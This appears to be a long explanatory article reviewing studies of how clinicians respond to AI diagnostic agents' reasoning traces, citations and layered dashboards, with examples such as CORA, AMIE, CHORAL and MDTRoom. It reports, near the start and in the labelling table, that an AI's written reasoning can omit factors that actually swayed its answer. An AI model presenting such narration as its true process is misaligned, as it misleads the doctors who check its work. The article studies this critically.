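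So the written reasoning helped produce the answer, but it left out a factor that swayed the answer. A clinician can agree with every sentence of the reasoning and still miss that factor.

### Clinicians rate 942 steps

Clinicians might be able to tell whether the displayed steps are a true record by judging the steps themselves. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried this in *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* with Deep-DxSearch, an agent that diagnoses patients from written case descriptions. At each step, the agent can reason, look up a disease guideline, match the patient with similar past cases, search the medical literature, or give a diagnosis.

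Three clinicians of different seniority rated 942 steps from 110 cases. The possible ratings were factual error, redundant (correct but unnecessary), valid (logical and grounded) and helpful (a key reference). They rated 99.3% of reasoning steps and 98.8% of guideline look-ups as valid or helpful. The share rated helpful varied more, from 34.9% for reasoning steps to 46.3% for look-ups and 76.1% for diagnosis steps.

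These are good results, and they suggest that outright errors were rare in the reasoning and look-up steps. But the clinicians rated whole runs less favorably. They graded 59.1% of runs "excellent" for overall correctness, the top of four grades, and considered 66.7% free of hallucinations. A case had between eight and nine steps on average. If 1% of steps of every kind failed, independently of one another, only about 8% of cases would contain a failed step, yet a third of the runs were not rated free of hallucinations. Perhaps the other kinds of step were worse, or the clinicians were stricter when rating whole runs. Either way, the step ratings are a poor guide to the quality of the run.

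The ratings are an even poorer guide to whether the diagnosis followed from the steps, because "valid" describes each step by itself. An agent could settle on a diagnosis at its second step and spend the next six collecting true statements that fit it, and every one could be rated "valid". The ratings also don't account for steps the agent should have taken but didn't. Zheng and colleagues had physicians examine 216 failures in which the right diagnosis was missing from the agent's top five. Premature closure, or finalising a diagnosis without enough evidence, contributed to 24 of the 108 cases of common diseases and 31 of the 108 cases of rare ones. The rating materials for the 942 steps also included the correct diagnosis, which may have made steps towards it look more helpful.

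The same paper gives some evidence that matching steps affect diagnoses on average. When the researchers removed the database of past patients, accuracy fell by 5.5% on common diseases and 4.1% on rare ones. For a particular patient, the doctor would still need to know whether a different match would change the diagnosis.

Deep-DxSearch also shows why an interface should be careful with the word "source". A separate language model condenses the retrieved documents before the agent reads them. The look-up really happened, but the agent read only a model's summary of the guideline.

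### Labels for the screen

A logged query with its result is evidence of what the agent fetched, and logged code with its output is evidence of what it calculated. A retrieved document is evidence of what the source states, provided the doctor can open the original. Anything the model wrote about these is a claim. It can still be useful, because it gives the doctor an argument to test against the patient, but it shouldn't appear as one more numbered step in the same typeface as the blood results. In the constructed case, the labels could look like this:

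| On the screen | Label |
|---|---|
| Creatinine 1.1 mg/dL | From the patient's record, with the date and a warning that a newer result exists |
| Kidney estimate 53 | Calculated, with the formula and "arithmetic checked, input out of date" |
| A condensed guideline passage | AI summary, with a link to the original |
| "The marker points to heart failure because…" | AI's explanation, may not be how it reached the answer |
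| Effect of the kidney estimate on the diagnosis | Not tested, or the result of a rerun with the newer value |

The last row will read "not tested" for nearly every step, because rerunning forty steps several times each would be slow and expensive. Rerunning is most worthwhile for a value that many later steps use, which in this run is the kidney estimate.

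## What happens when clinicians are shown the steps

Labels like these are worth having only if they help doctors make better decisions, and studies of people shown an AI's steps don't always measure that. Some measure which display people prefer. Others measure trust, meaning how willing people are to act on the output. Only some measure accuracy, meaning whether the person's final decision is right. A doctor could prefer a display, trust the agent more because of it, and still make more mistakes.

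Clinicians say they want to see the reasons for a recommendation. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 intensive care and emergency clinicians in Atlanta for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, and 45 agreed that understanding an AI's output increases their trust in it. Seven of the 11 clinicians they interviewed preferred a recommendation linked to evidence. But 45 of the 57 also agreed that relying too much on AI puts patients at risk. The study used mock-up alerts, so it can't show whether linked evidence leads to better decisions.

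### Good traces, wrong answers

In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked three physicians to compare traces from two versions of the same model, OpenAI's o3. One version had tools for searching the literature, doing clinical calculations and examining images, and its trace showed when it used them. The other had no tools, so its trace contained only written reasoning. The 315 cases came from medical exams, textbooks and image quizzes, and each had an image and a single correct answer. The physicians weren't told which version had produced which trace, although they could probably tell from the list of searches.

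Clinicians preferred the agentic trace in 265 cases (84.13%). The share was highest for treatment questions (89.57%) and lowest for diagnosis (79.11%). One case may show why they preferred the trace. A 24-year-old woman with poorly controlled asthma had a very fast heartbeat, and both versions first proposed adenosine, the standard drug. The version with tools then checked the drug against her history, searched for guidance and found a warning that adenosine can dangerously narrow the airways of people with asthma. It changed its answer to verapamil, which was correct.

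The researchers used the physicians' notes and the tool logs to assign each preference a main reason. In 119 of the 265 cases, the reason was that the agent cited guidelines or literature. In 69 it was that the agent pointed to the relevant part of an image, in 66 that it corrected itself, and in 11 that it used a calculator.

In the other 50 cases (15.87%), the physicians rejected the agentic trace. They could reject both traces, so a rejection doesn't mean they preferred the version without tools. The most common reason, in 21 cases, was circular reasoning. The agent kept searching or criticising its own answer without getting any further, and the physicians found the resulting trace unreliable and slow to read. In 15 cases the agent misapplied a source it had found, in 10 it misread the image, and in four it left a conflict between its tools unresolved. A misapplied source is harder to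 spot in a trace than a loop, because the reader has to know what the source means for the patient.

With tools, o3 answered only 110 of 315 cases (34.9%) correctly, according to an AI judge that compared its answers with the key. So at least 155 of the 265 traces the physicians preferred ended in a wrong answer, which makes the preference figures less reassuring. The physicians didn't necessarily judge poorly, because a trace can be better than the alternative and still reach the wrong diagnosis. The version without tools was correct in about 22% of cases by the paper's own counts, so some of the preference for the agentic traces may reflect better answers rather than the visible steps.

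The physicians also ranked the final answers of both versions and of an older model, GPT-4o, by how willing they would be to adopt them. The agentic answer came first in 154 cases. Preference for the agentic trace was only loosely associated with willingness to adopt its answer. In 112 of the 265 cases where the physicians preferred that trace, they ranked another model's answer higher.

Yan and colleagues report that physicians over-relied on the agentic answer in 23.9% of the cases where it was wrong, meaning they ranked it first. This figure is hard to interpret because the physicians had to rank one of the three answers first even if all of them were wrong. Random ranking would put the agentic answer first a third of the time. The same problem affects the finding that physicians distrusted 52.9% of the correct answers from the version without tools. When both versions were right, only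 one could come first, and the other counted as distrusted.

The study used o3, an older model, because newer ones hide their tool use and intermediate steps from the user.

### What only the doctor knows

A doctor often knows something about the patient that the agent doesn't. In the constructed case, suppose the breathless woman tells the doctor that she spent most of last week in bed with a bad back. Lying still for days raises the risk of a blood clot, but the bed rest isn't in her record. Reading the agent's reasoning might remind the doctor to consider the bed rest, or might convince the doctor so thoroughly that she gives it too little weight.

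Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested this with 752 online participants, who were not clinicians. They played hiring managers and decided which candidates to hire, with ten past decisions as a guide. For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI both had ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, the participants also had a rating for personality fit, which carried the most weight in the formula that determined the right answer. The researchers told them the AI didn't have this rating.

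Participants made their own decision on each candidate, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision. The researchers randomly assigned them to see none of the AI's reasoning, one paragraph of it, or a longer version with three lines of argument.

| Reasoning shown | Agreed with the AI, same information | Agreed with the AI, extra rating | Gain in accuracy with the extra rating |
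|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

The extra rating improved accuracy in every group, and participants who had it appropriately agreed with the AI less often. But those who saw reasoning reduced their agreement by less and gained less from the rating. Shortening the reasoning made little difference. Participants decided for themselves first and were told what the AI was missing, but these measures weren't enough to prevent this effect of seeing reasoning.

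The effect is modest, at two to three points of accuracy gain, and its size is uncertain. The gain is the difference in accuracy between the two halves of the experiment. Chen and colleagues report that reasoning slightly improved accuracy in the first half, when the AI was the better judge, so the smaller gain could be partly due to a higher starting point.

The kind of reasoning matters too. For the extensive version, the researchers had a language model rewrite the AI's raw reasoning as three reasons supporting its decision. Participants therefore read an argument for the answer, which is closer to narrated reasoning than to a log. The result is a reason for caution about sentences like "the marker points to heart failure because…", but we can't infer from it whether a dated blood result would have the same effect.

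Doctors might also respond differently from online participants. Chen and colleagues suggest that experts could be harder to sway because they are more confident in their own knowledge, or easier to sway if the AI uses the authoritative jargon of their field.

### Two measures of reliance

A doctor agreeing with an AI more often is good when the AI is right and bad when it is wrong, but total agreement combines the two. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used two measures that separate them. Both count only decisions where the advice could change whether the doctor is right.

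*Relative AI reliance* covers decisions where the doctor's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. It is the share in which she switched to the AI's answer:

relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's correct answer ÷ all decisions where the doctor was first wrong and the AI right

*Relative self-reliance* covers the opposite situation, where her first answer was right and the AI's was wrong:

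relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept ÷ all decisions where the doctor was first right and the AI wrong

A doctor who always follows the AI scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and one who always ignores it scores the reverse. The ideal is 100% on both measures.

In the study, 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. The AI agent, CORA, searches guidelines and a textbook, and searches again if it judges that it hasn't found enough, up to three rounds. The physicians didn't see those searches. After giving their own answer, they saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and then kept or changed their own answer.

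The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. They also got a second look at every question, and no comparison group reconsidered without CORA, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again. Even with help, they did no better than CORA alone, which answered about 86% of the eligible questions correctly.

Relative AI reliance was 64.3% and relative self-reliance was 64.6%, but both varied sharply with whether the physician thought at least one cited passage supported CORA's answer.

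| Situation | At least one passage rated as supporting | No passage rated as supporting |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor first wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Doctor first right, CORA wrong: kept her own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians who saw passages offered in support of a wrong answer from CORA gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Those passages can't have established the wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the physicians were persuaded by passages that were about the right disease or drug but lacked the evidence needed to settle the question.

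Apparent support was a useful clue to whether CORA was right, although the physicians relied on it too much. On questions where most raters saw support, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% where they didn't.

### What the citation result can't show

Resistance to wrong advice was 92% without a supporting citation and 35% with one, but the citations weren't randomised, so the difference may not be their effect. Every physician saw citations with every answer, and whether an answer counted as supported depended on that physician's own rating, made after seeing the answer. Physicians already half persuaded by a wrong answer may have rated its sources generously, and those sure of their own answer may have rated them harshly. Either habit could produce the pattern in the table even if the citations had no effect.

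The figures for wrong advice also come from only 48 decisions. The 95% confidence intervals are about 17% to 53% for the supported answers and 79% to 100% for the unsupported ones. These ranges don't overlap, so the association is probably real, but its size is uncertain and its cause is unknown.

The study also differed from ordinary practice. Its questions came from the 45.5% of a larger set for which CORA classified the evidence it had found as sufficient. The physicians had to rate every passage, with relevant sentences highlighted for them. A busy doctor might see that an answer has a citation but never open it.

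Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would help settle the question. Physicians would see right and wrong answers, each paired with a source that supports it, one that only matches its topic, one that contradicts it, or no source. If physicians were more likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with an on-topic source, the source would be the cause.

Until then, we can at least ask how accurate an agent must be for this degree of reliance to help. Take the disagreements where a source appears to support the AI and either the doctor or the AI is right. Let *p* be the share in which the AI is right. At the rates in the table, doctors correct 76.9% of their errors and give up 65.2% of their correct answers. The gains equal the losses when

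0.769 × p = 0.652 × (1 − p), so p ≈ 0.46

In the study, CORA was right in 121 of these 144 disagreements (84%), and the physicians corrected 93 wrong answers but changed 15 right ones to wrong. If they responded the same way to an AI that was right in fewer than 46% of such disagreements, they would lose more correct answers than they gained. Doctors might learn to distrust such a system over time, but only if they found out when it had been wrong, and the physicians in this study never found out.

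### Confidence rises either way

A doctor wouldn't need to read a whole trace if she could tell from a single number, such as the agent's own confidence, that the answer was likely to be wrong. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) examined this possibility using real patients' conversations with AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text and suggests possible diagnoses.

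At a primary care practice in Boston, 100 patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, while a physician watched for safety problems. The clinicians who then saw the patients received a summary and the transcript, which included the possible diagnoses. The researchers withheld AMIE's reasoning traces, largely because they were too long for the clinicians to review before the visit.

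Even the shorter material often went unread. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 patients who completed both the chat and the visit, and in 16 of them they said they had no chance to look at the transcript or summary. This was partly because staff had to email the documents separately from the patient record. In the other 44 surveys, clinicians found preparing with AMIE helpful in 75%, trusted its information in 64%, and thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 57%. These are opinions, and the study had no comparison group, so we can't tell from it whether the clinicians made better diagnoses.

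The researchers did measure AMIE's own accuracy by comparing its list of possible diagnoses with the diagnosis in each patient's chart eight weeks later. The list included that diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 88 of the 98 patients (90%) and put it first for 55 (56%).

During each chat, AMIE kept a working list of diagnoses with a probability for each. Confidence here is the probability of the diagnosis at the top. *Entropy* measures how widely the probability is spread over the list:

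entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

Two equally likely diagnoses give an entropy of 1. If one becomes 90% likely and the other 10%, the entropy falls to 0.47. Falling entropy therefore means the system is settling on an answer.

On average, AMIE's confidence rose and entropy fell as the chats went on, both in the 55 that ended with the correct diagnosis ranked first and in the 43 that didn't. Uncertainty did not differ significantly between the two groups. Accuracy improved during the successful chats but ended about where it started in the others. Knowing that AMIE was becoming more certain would therefore have told a doctor little about whether it was right.

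With so few chats, the study could have missed a small difference. Also, 33 of the 43 failures were near misses, with the right diagnosis lower on the list. Still, a warning based on AMIE's confidence would probably have been a poor guide to which patients needed a second look.

Brodeur and colleagues conclude that giving physicians reasoning traces alone is unlikely to improve their diagnoses. That goes beyond their evidence, because no clinician in the study saw a trace, and confidence and entropy are only two numbers taken from one. A trace might also show that AMIE's reasoning left out a clot as a possible diagnosis, which a doctor could act on whatever the confidence score.

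### Testing the agent or explaining the answer

Perhaps hospitals should ask for proof that the agent works instead of explanations, as *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argued. It described the available explanation methods as unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients, and rigorous validation as a more direct route to safe AI. Validation means testing a system on patients whose outcomes are known, including patients from hospitals that had no part in building it.

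Doctors already prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials show that they help. *To explain or not to explain* argues that software's performance may similarly matter more than explanations of its outputs, provided that those outputs are accurate enough and validated. It also cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise, and warns that clinicians may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause.

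Some of this criticism applies less to an agent's log. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, for example, criticises explanations that software generates after a prediction, because they can be unstable and a poor match for how the model works. This criticism is fair for narrated reasoning, but not for a record of which blood test the agent fetched.

Validation compares the agent's conclusions with what later happened to patients, so it also lets a hospital count errors that no one reading the steps would have noticed, including those caused by a step the agent never took.

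The usual reply is that a doctor treats one patient at a time, and needs some way to recognise the patient for whom a generally reliable system is wrong. A small calculation shows why an average doesn't provide one. Suppose an agent is right for 95% of ordinary patients but only 50% of an unusual group that makes up 2% of the total. Its overall accuracy is

0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.50 ≈ 0.94

or 94%, almost the same as if the unusual group didn't exist. Someone could test that group separately, but only after realising that it was different. And a doctor with one of these patients in front of her would see a validated accuracy of 94% when the real figure for that patient was 50%.

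Validation also applies to a particular version of a system. Halfway through the AMIE study, the researchers replaced the underlying model with a faster one from the same family because the chats had become slow. They expected little loss of performance and may well be right, but results from the first 50 patients don't establish it.

The hiring experiment supports part of the case for keeping human judgement involved. Information available only to the participants raised accuracy by at least 15 points in every group, though the researchers had designed the task so that this information would matter. But the experiment counts against giving people a persuasive explanation when they judge, because the groups that read one gained less from what only they knew.

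This suggests showing the doctor what the agent knew before showing her its argument. In the constructed case, the line "clot less likely; no recent bed rest recorded" would let her correct the agent in seconds, because the patient has just told her otherwise. A fluent paragraph on why heart failure fits might distract her from the error. *The regulation of artificial intelligence for health in Brazil* similarly argues that explaining the entire decision process is neither feasible nor necessary, but that an explanation is essential when someone needs to find a failure in a specific part of the system.

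None of these studies gave one group of clinicians the agent's inputs, another its argument and a third only its answer, and then compared how many decisions each group got right. Until a study does, validation is the stronger basis for deciding whether a hospital should use an agent at all. But to decide whether to follow the agent for the woman who spent last week in bed, the GP still needs to know what information the agent lacked.

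## Displays that put the steps beneath a summary

Many designers use drill-down, with a summary on top and the steps beneath it, so that a GP can check an agent's work without reading forty steps. But if she has the wrong idea of what the agent did, she won't find that out from a step she never opens.

### Overview first

In 1996 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman published a rule for displaying large collections of data: "overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". In the constructed case, the overview is the summary with its diagnosis of heart failure. The doctor could then filter for steps that depend on the creatinine result, which cuts the list from forty steps to nine. The details are the query in step 4 and the value and date it returned. If a list only folds and unfolds, the doctor can't filter it and has to guess which line to open.

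Software designers use a related practice called *progressive disclosure*, in which the screen shows what most people need most of the time and puts the rest behind a button or link.

In 2014, human-factors researchers led by Jessie Chen at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed three levels of transparency, based on what a person needs to know to supervise a robot. Level 1 covers what the agent is doing and trying to achieve, level 2 covers its reasons, and level 3 covers what it expects to happen and how uncertain it is. Because the levels are kinds of information rather than a display order, a clinical display could reasonably put the uncertainty from level 3 at the top. With an agent built on a language model, level 2 is mostly narrated reasoning.

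Designers have applied such ideas to medicine for years, often with little evidence. Sheng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare*, reviewed 43 papers on AI interfaces for health professionals. They included only papers that gave reasons for their designs, but noted that designers justified some recurring patterns mainly with their own views. They then interviewed 12 health professionals about the patterns, which could only show whether the layouts sounded useful to them.

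### What three systems show first

*CHORAL* (Koh, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for psychiatrists who see a patient every few weeks and know little about the time in between. The system uses phone data on activity, movement, sleep and phone use, along with short weekly questionnaires. One agent compares the last seven days with the patient's own earlier weeks. Four other agents then interpret that comparison, one each for depression, anxiety, stress and sleep, without access to one another's conclusions.

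Each of the four agents can ask once for more of the older record. If the record can't answer a question, such as why a patient stopped going out, CHORAL passes it on for the psychiatrist to ask. An orchestrator then merges the four appraisals. The agents check whether the merged version represents them fairly and can ask for changes in up to three rounds.

The dashboard opens with a summary of the patient's current state, recent changes, the main evidence and points for the next visit. The four separate appraisals are beneath this summary. A further view shows the orchestrator's first synthesis and which agents agreed with it. The most detailed view shows the evidence for and against individual claims, with any rewording an agent suggested.

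Every piece of evidence has an identifier that names the patient, the type of data, the week and the item, so a statement can link to the evidence it cites. In a test on 740 weeks of data, about 0.003% of CHORAL's citations failed to match an identifier in the record. A match means that the cited evidence exists, but Koh and colleagues didn't measure whether it supported the statement.

*Within the MDT Room* (Kuai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents MDTRoom, a system for diagnosing rare diseases that imitates the multidisciplinary team meeting, where hospital specialists discuss a difficult case. The clinician types in the case, and a language model sorts it into items such as symptoms and lab results. She corrects the list and chooses which AI specialists will then debate the diagnosis over several rounds. Earlier systems of this kind produced a diagnosis and a long transcript, and clinicians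 complained that the text came too fast for them to correct.

MDTRoom divides the screen into three panels. One keeps the patient's data in view throughout, with badges that show which specialists relied on each item and for which diagnosis. An item also gets a conflict badge if two specialists draw different conclusions from it. The discussion panel has a card for each specialist in each round, showing the current diagnosis and whether it has changed. Clicking the card opens the reasoning and sources. The last panel lists unresolved and resolved disagreements separately and has a button that highlights the disputed data.

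So MDTRoom keeps the patient's data easy to find. Nine of the 12 people who tried it said this changed how they read. With a transcript, they read the agents' reasoning and then searched for the data behind it, but with MDTRoom they judged the flagged data for themselves before reading the agents' interpretation. The hiring experiment gives some reason to prefer this order.

If the badges come from the agents' own citations, they may leave out some of what influenced each agent.

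*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) studies AICare, which is closer to a risk calculator than to an agent. It predicts whether a dialysis patient will die within a year, or whether a woman expecting twins or more will give birth early. The main screen shows a curve of the patient's risk over successive visits, a list of test results ranked by their influence on the prediction, and a short text written by a language model. Clicking a test result draws its history over the risk curve. A separate view compares the patient with others.

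### Better ratings for finding something to dispute

Koh and colleagues had 22 psychiatry clinicians, 14 of them still in training, review four cases each. The clinicians used CHORAL for two cases and a simpler version for the other two. In the simpler version, a single agent wrote all four appraisals and the overall assessment in one go, so there was no review to inspect. Kuai and colleagues had 12 participants diagnose one case with MDTRoom and another with the same kind of agent debate shown as a plain transcript. The table gives average ratings out of 7.

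| System | What participants rated | Comparison version | Layered version | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHORAL | Finding alternative interpretations | 4.25 | 5.41 | Yes |
| CHORAL | Finding grounds to challenge the AI | 4.45 | 5.07 | Yes |
| CHORAL | Telling what to rely on from what to verify | 4.61 | 5.11 | Yes |
| CHORAL | Evidence supported their appraisal | 4.75 | 5.20 | Yes |
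| CHORAL | Amount and organisation of information | 4.70 | 4.50 | No |
| CHORAL | Fit with existing workflow | 4.57 | 4.70 | No |
| MDTRoom | Following how agents' opinions changed | 3.75 | 6.17 | Yes |
| MDTRoom | Seeing why agents disagreed | 3.25 | 5.58 | Yes |
| MDTRoom | Feeling like an active collaborator | 4.00 | 6.08 | Yes |
| MDTRoom | Understanding the reasoning overall | 4.75 | 5.33 | No |
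| MDTRoom | Confidence in the diagnosis | 5.42 | 5.67 | No |
| MDTRoom | Own performance | 4.67 | 4.67 | No |

CHORAL's largest gain over the simpler version was in finding alternative interpretations. This is also its least surprising gain, because only CHORAL has a screen showing disagreements between agents, and the rating partly reflects that people noticed it.

The improvement in readers' grounds for challenging a conclusion is more informative. One participant said that with the simpler version, a reader who disagreed with the conclusion still had to work out which part of the reasoning was wrong. Another said that CHORAL turned a vague doubt into the specific objection that an interpretation was too strong for the evidence.

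The clinicians in the CHORAL study answered 13 questions, and only the four differences marked "yes" remained significant after correction for the number of questions. CHORAL did not clearly help them decide which concern to deal with first. Several explained that the order depends on information the data don't contain, such as why the patient came in, what treatment they are having and recent events in their life.

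Participants also reported less mental demand with MDTRoom than with the transcript (3.83 against 5.42) and less frustration (1.58 against 2.83), and all 12 preferred it. They felt much more involved in the diagnosis, but their average rating of their own performance was the same with both.

### What the ratings leave open

A rating of how easy it is to find grounds for a challenge doesn't measure how often people successfully challenge wrong conclusions. Neither study reports that, or how often participants reached the right answer, although both teams could probably have measured it. Koh and colleagues knew how each person's symptoms had developed after the week displayed, so they could have asked the clinicians to predict this and scored their predictions. MDTRoom's participants gave a working diagnosis for cases that a senior physician had designed, which presumably had a correct answer.

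The forecasts beneath CHORAL's dashboard were not very accurate. Koh and colleagues measured them by balanced accuracy, the average of two rates: how often the system recognises people who will have high symptoms, and how often it recognises those who won't. CHORAL scored 0.673, the simpler single-agent version scored 0.639, and assuming that nobody's state would change scored 0.672. That assumption can never predict a deterioration, whereas CHORAL predicted 118 of 295 (40%), but only 29% of CHORAL's warnings that someone would get worse were correct. The data came from college students, so rates among psychiatric patients could differ.

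A doctor using such a system would often need to reject its warnings, so it matters a lot whether the lower layers help her see which ones are wrong.

It is also unclear how much of CHORAL's advantage came from the display. CHORAL averaged 16.1 model calls per case and the simpler version 3.6, so the analyses differed as well as the screens. Clinicians may have found more alternatives only because CHORAL had produced more. Koh and colleagues acknowledge this. A cleaner experiment would run CHORAL once for each case, then show one group of clinicians the full dashboard and another group the same dashboard without the lower layers.

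MDTRoom's comparison is better in this respect, because both versions used the same model and the same set-up of agents. But participants with the transcript also couldn't send a correction to one chosen specialist. That, rather than the layout, could account for much of the difference in how much participants felt like active collaborators. A long unformatted transcript is also a weak baseline. The study didn't compare a layered display with a short summary, which is the choice a busy clinician would more often face.

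MDTRoom is meant for rare diseases, which are hard even for specialists, but ten of the 12 participants were between 20 and 27 years old. The other two, aged 39 and 46, each had 15 years' experience. The experience figures presumably include medical school, since one 21-year-old was listed with three years. People early in their training may value a display that organises a case for them more than a consultant would, and may be worse at noticing when it is wrong.

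Of the three, only AICare has figures on how often clinicians decided correctly, and these come from eight kidney clinicians at one hospital. Each judged five patients with AICare and five from an ordinary digital summary of the record. They were right in 29 of 40 judgements (72.5%) with AICare and 25 of 40 (62.5%) without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AICare's own model was right for eight of the ten patients, so the clinicians using AICare did no better than the model alone.

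The group that Zhu and colleagues call senior went from 14 correct out of 25 to 20, and the group they call junior went from 11 out of 15 to 9. Neither change was significant. Confidence rose more clearly, from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5 across all 16 clinicians. Among the juniors it rose from 3.00 to 3.69. It would be a serious fault in the design if juniors became more confident while making more mistakes, but two extra errors are too few to show that this happened.

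The researchers deliberately included patients for whom the model was wrong, so they could have reported how often clinicians followed a wrong prediction, as Chanda and colleagues did for CORA. They give only overall accuracy. Their interviews contain one example of a clinician catching an error. A chief physician noticed that AICare's text named digestive disease as a risk factor when the recorded value was zero. She could spot the contradiction because the display showed the data as well as the text. She also said that a doctor can't trust a conclusion that contradicts clinical common sense.

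### How often anyone looks underneath

A lower layer exposes an error only if the clinician opens it and then notices what is wrong. Suppose the GP opens the kidney calculation for one patient in five, and spots the out-of-date blood test half the time she does. The chance that she catches the error is

0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10

or 10%. If the date were in the summary and she noticed it just as readily, the chance would be 50%. Both inputs are invented, but the calculation shows why designers need to know how often clinicians open the layers they build.

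Zhu and colleagues used screen recordings of 12 clinicians to count how often each one paged or scrolled through the list of risk factors, hovered over the risk curve to read values, and moved between past trends and current results. The nine seniors averaged 2.04, 2.13 and 1.69 of these actions, respectively, and the three juniors averaged 0.93, 0.60 and 0.40. The paper gives no unit, but the counts are presumably per patient. It also doesn't report how often clinicians clicked a result to see its history, which is the clearest case of drill-down.

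The researchers conclude that experienced clinicians tested the AI's logic, a practice they call "adversarial verification", while juniors relied on the system to structure their analysis. The claim about experienced clinicians fits what some of them said in interviews. The comparison with juniors is much weaker than it appears from the statistics, and not only because there were just three juniors.

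The paper defines juniors as people with five years' experience or less. All three juniors in the recordings worked at the same hospital, but the paper's list of participants shows only one person there with that little experience. The other two were probably the hospital's two nurses, who had 11 to 15 years each, in which case the study partly compared doctors with nurses.

The seniors also spent longer on each patient, 132 seconds against 75 for the juniors, which gave them time for more actions. If the counts are per patient, seniors paged through the list about 0.9 times a minute and juniors about 0.7, a small difference. Their hovering rates still differ, at about 1.0 a minute for seniors and 0.5 for juniors. But people may hover over a chart to check a value or because they are struggling to read it, and several participants complained that the charts were cluttered.

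The evidence for the other two systems is what participants said they did. Seven of MDTRoom's 12 participants said they opened the cards selectively, to see which specialists agreed with a diagnosis they already had in mind. Four said they started from the final consensus and worked back to find who had changed their opinion and why. Working back seems more likely to turn up a mistake, because it leads the reader to the point where a specialist's opinion changed. Those who opened cards selectively could have been testing their diagnosis or just looking for support for it, as with the exercise counsellors.

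One of CHORAL's clinicians said they "probably wouldn't read the whole deliberation from top to bottom" during a visit. Another said they wouldn't read every exchange between the agents, but felt more comfortable "just knowing that the final answer was checked from several angles". But all of CHORAL's agents run on the same model, GPT-5-mini, and Koh and colleagues warn that agreement among the agents isn't independent confirmation. A dashboard that shows "reviewed by four agents" at the top could therefore make a doctor less careful, even if the review beneath it is useful to doctors who open it.

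### Reasoning depth and presentation depth

Koh and colleagues distinguish *reasoning depth*, how much intermediate analysis a system does, from *presentation depth*, how much of that analysis it shows the clinician. A designer can choose the two separately. CHORAL processed about 392,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often less than a word) for each case, five times as many as the simpler version, but it need not display five times as much. A system that makes a single model call can still fill the screen with its output.

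The distinction helps explain CHORAL's mixed ratings. Clinicians valued the extra analysis when they wanted to question a conclusion, but they rated the amount of information no better than before, and two called the added text a burden during a visit. One wanted to see only "where they disagreed, what changed, and what is still unresolved". Koh and colleagues suggest condensing routine agreement and repeated evidence, and showing the full detail on request.

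They also suggest changing how much detail is shown depending on when the clinician is looking. Their participants saw more use for the detailed layers before a visit, when a psychiatrist has time to look at a disagreement, than with the patient in the room. This suits planned follow-up better than general practice, where the GP may not know why a patient has come until the visit starts. Even in planned care, clinicians may not have time before a visit, as some in the AMIE study found.

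Zhu and colleagues propose something similar for the next version of AICare, which would open with a "synthesis layer" showing only the overall risk trend and its three main drivers. The full list of factors and the comparison with other patients would appear on request, or when the software detected something unusual. They also want each statement in the AI's text to link to the data behind it. The clinicians in the study used a version that put much more on the screen at once.

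In this proposal, experts would open the underlying steps only when the summary contradicts their intuition. That saves time, but it misses cases where the doctor and the AI make the same mistake. A GP who already suspects heart failure would find nothing to object to in the summary, so she would have no reason to open the layer containing the old creatinine result.

A display of disagreements between agents can also miss errors. In the constructed run, the seven later steps all receive the same kidney estimate, so they have no basis for disagreeing about it. CHORAL's four agents likewise interpret one comparison that a single agent prepared, and MDTRoom's specialists all work from one list of items that a language model extracted. An error in this shared input reaches every agent, and they may all agree on it. MDTRoom at least asks the clinician to correct the list before the debate begins,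 when she has only a short set of facts to check and no agent has yet argued for a diagnosis.

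## Choosing which steps to bring forward

A layered display leaves the doctor to guess which of the forty steps to open. With *adaptive disclosure*, software decides for each step whether to bring it forward, depending on the case, the clinician and the agent's uncertainty. In the constructed case, it might put the date of the creatinine result on the first screen and leave the unit conversions in a lower layer. The software has to estimate which steps are worth her time before anyone has looked at them.

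### The value of reading one step

NASA had a similar problem in the 1990s, when engineers at Mission Control watched the Space Shuttle's engines on crowded screens and sometimes had to decide quickly whether to stop a burn. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 1995) proposed that software compare the action an expert would choose from the data on the screen with the one she would choose after seeing one more item. The software evaluates both actions using all the data it has. If the extra item wouldn't change her action, it has no value. If it would lead to a better action, its value is the expected improvement minus the loss caused by the delay while she reads it.

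A prototype used these values to highlight readings in colour. Horvitz and Barry report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic, but they give no figures on whether anyone made better decisions.

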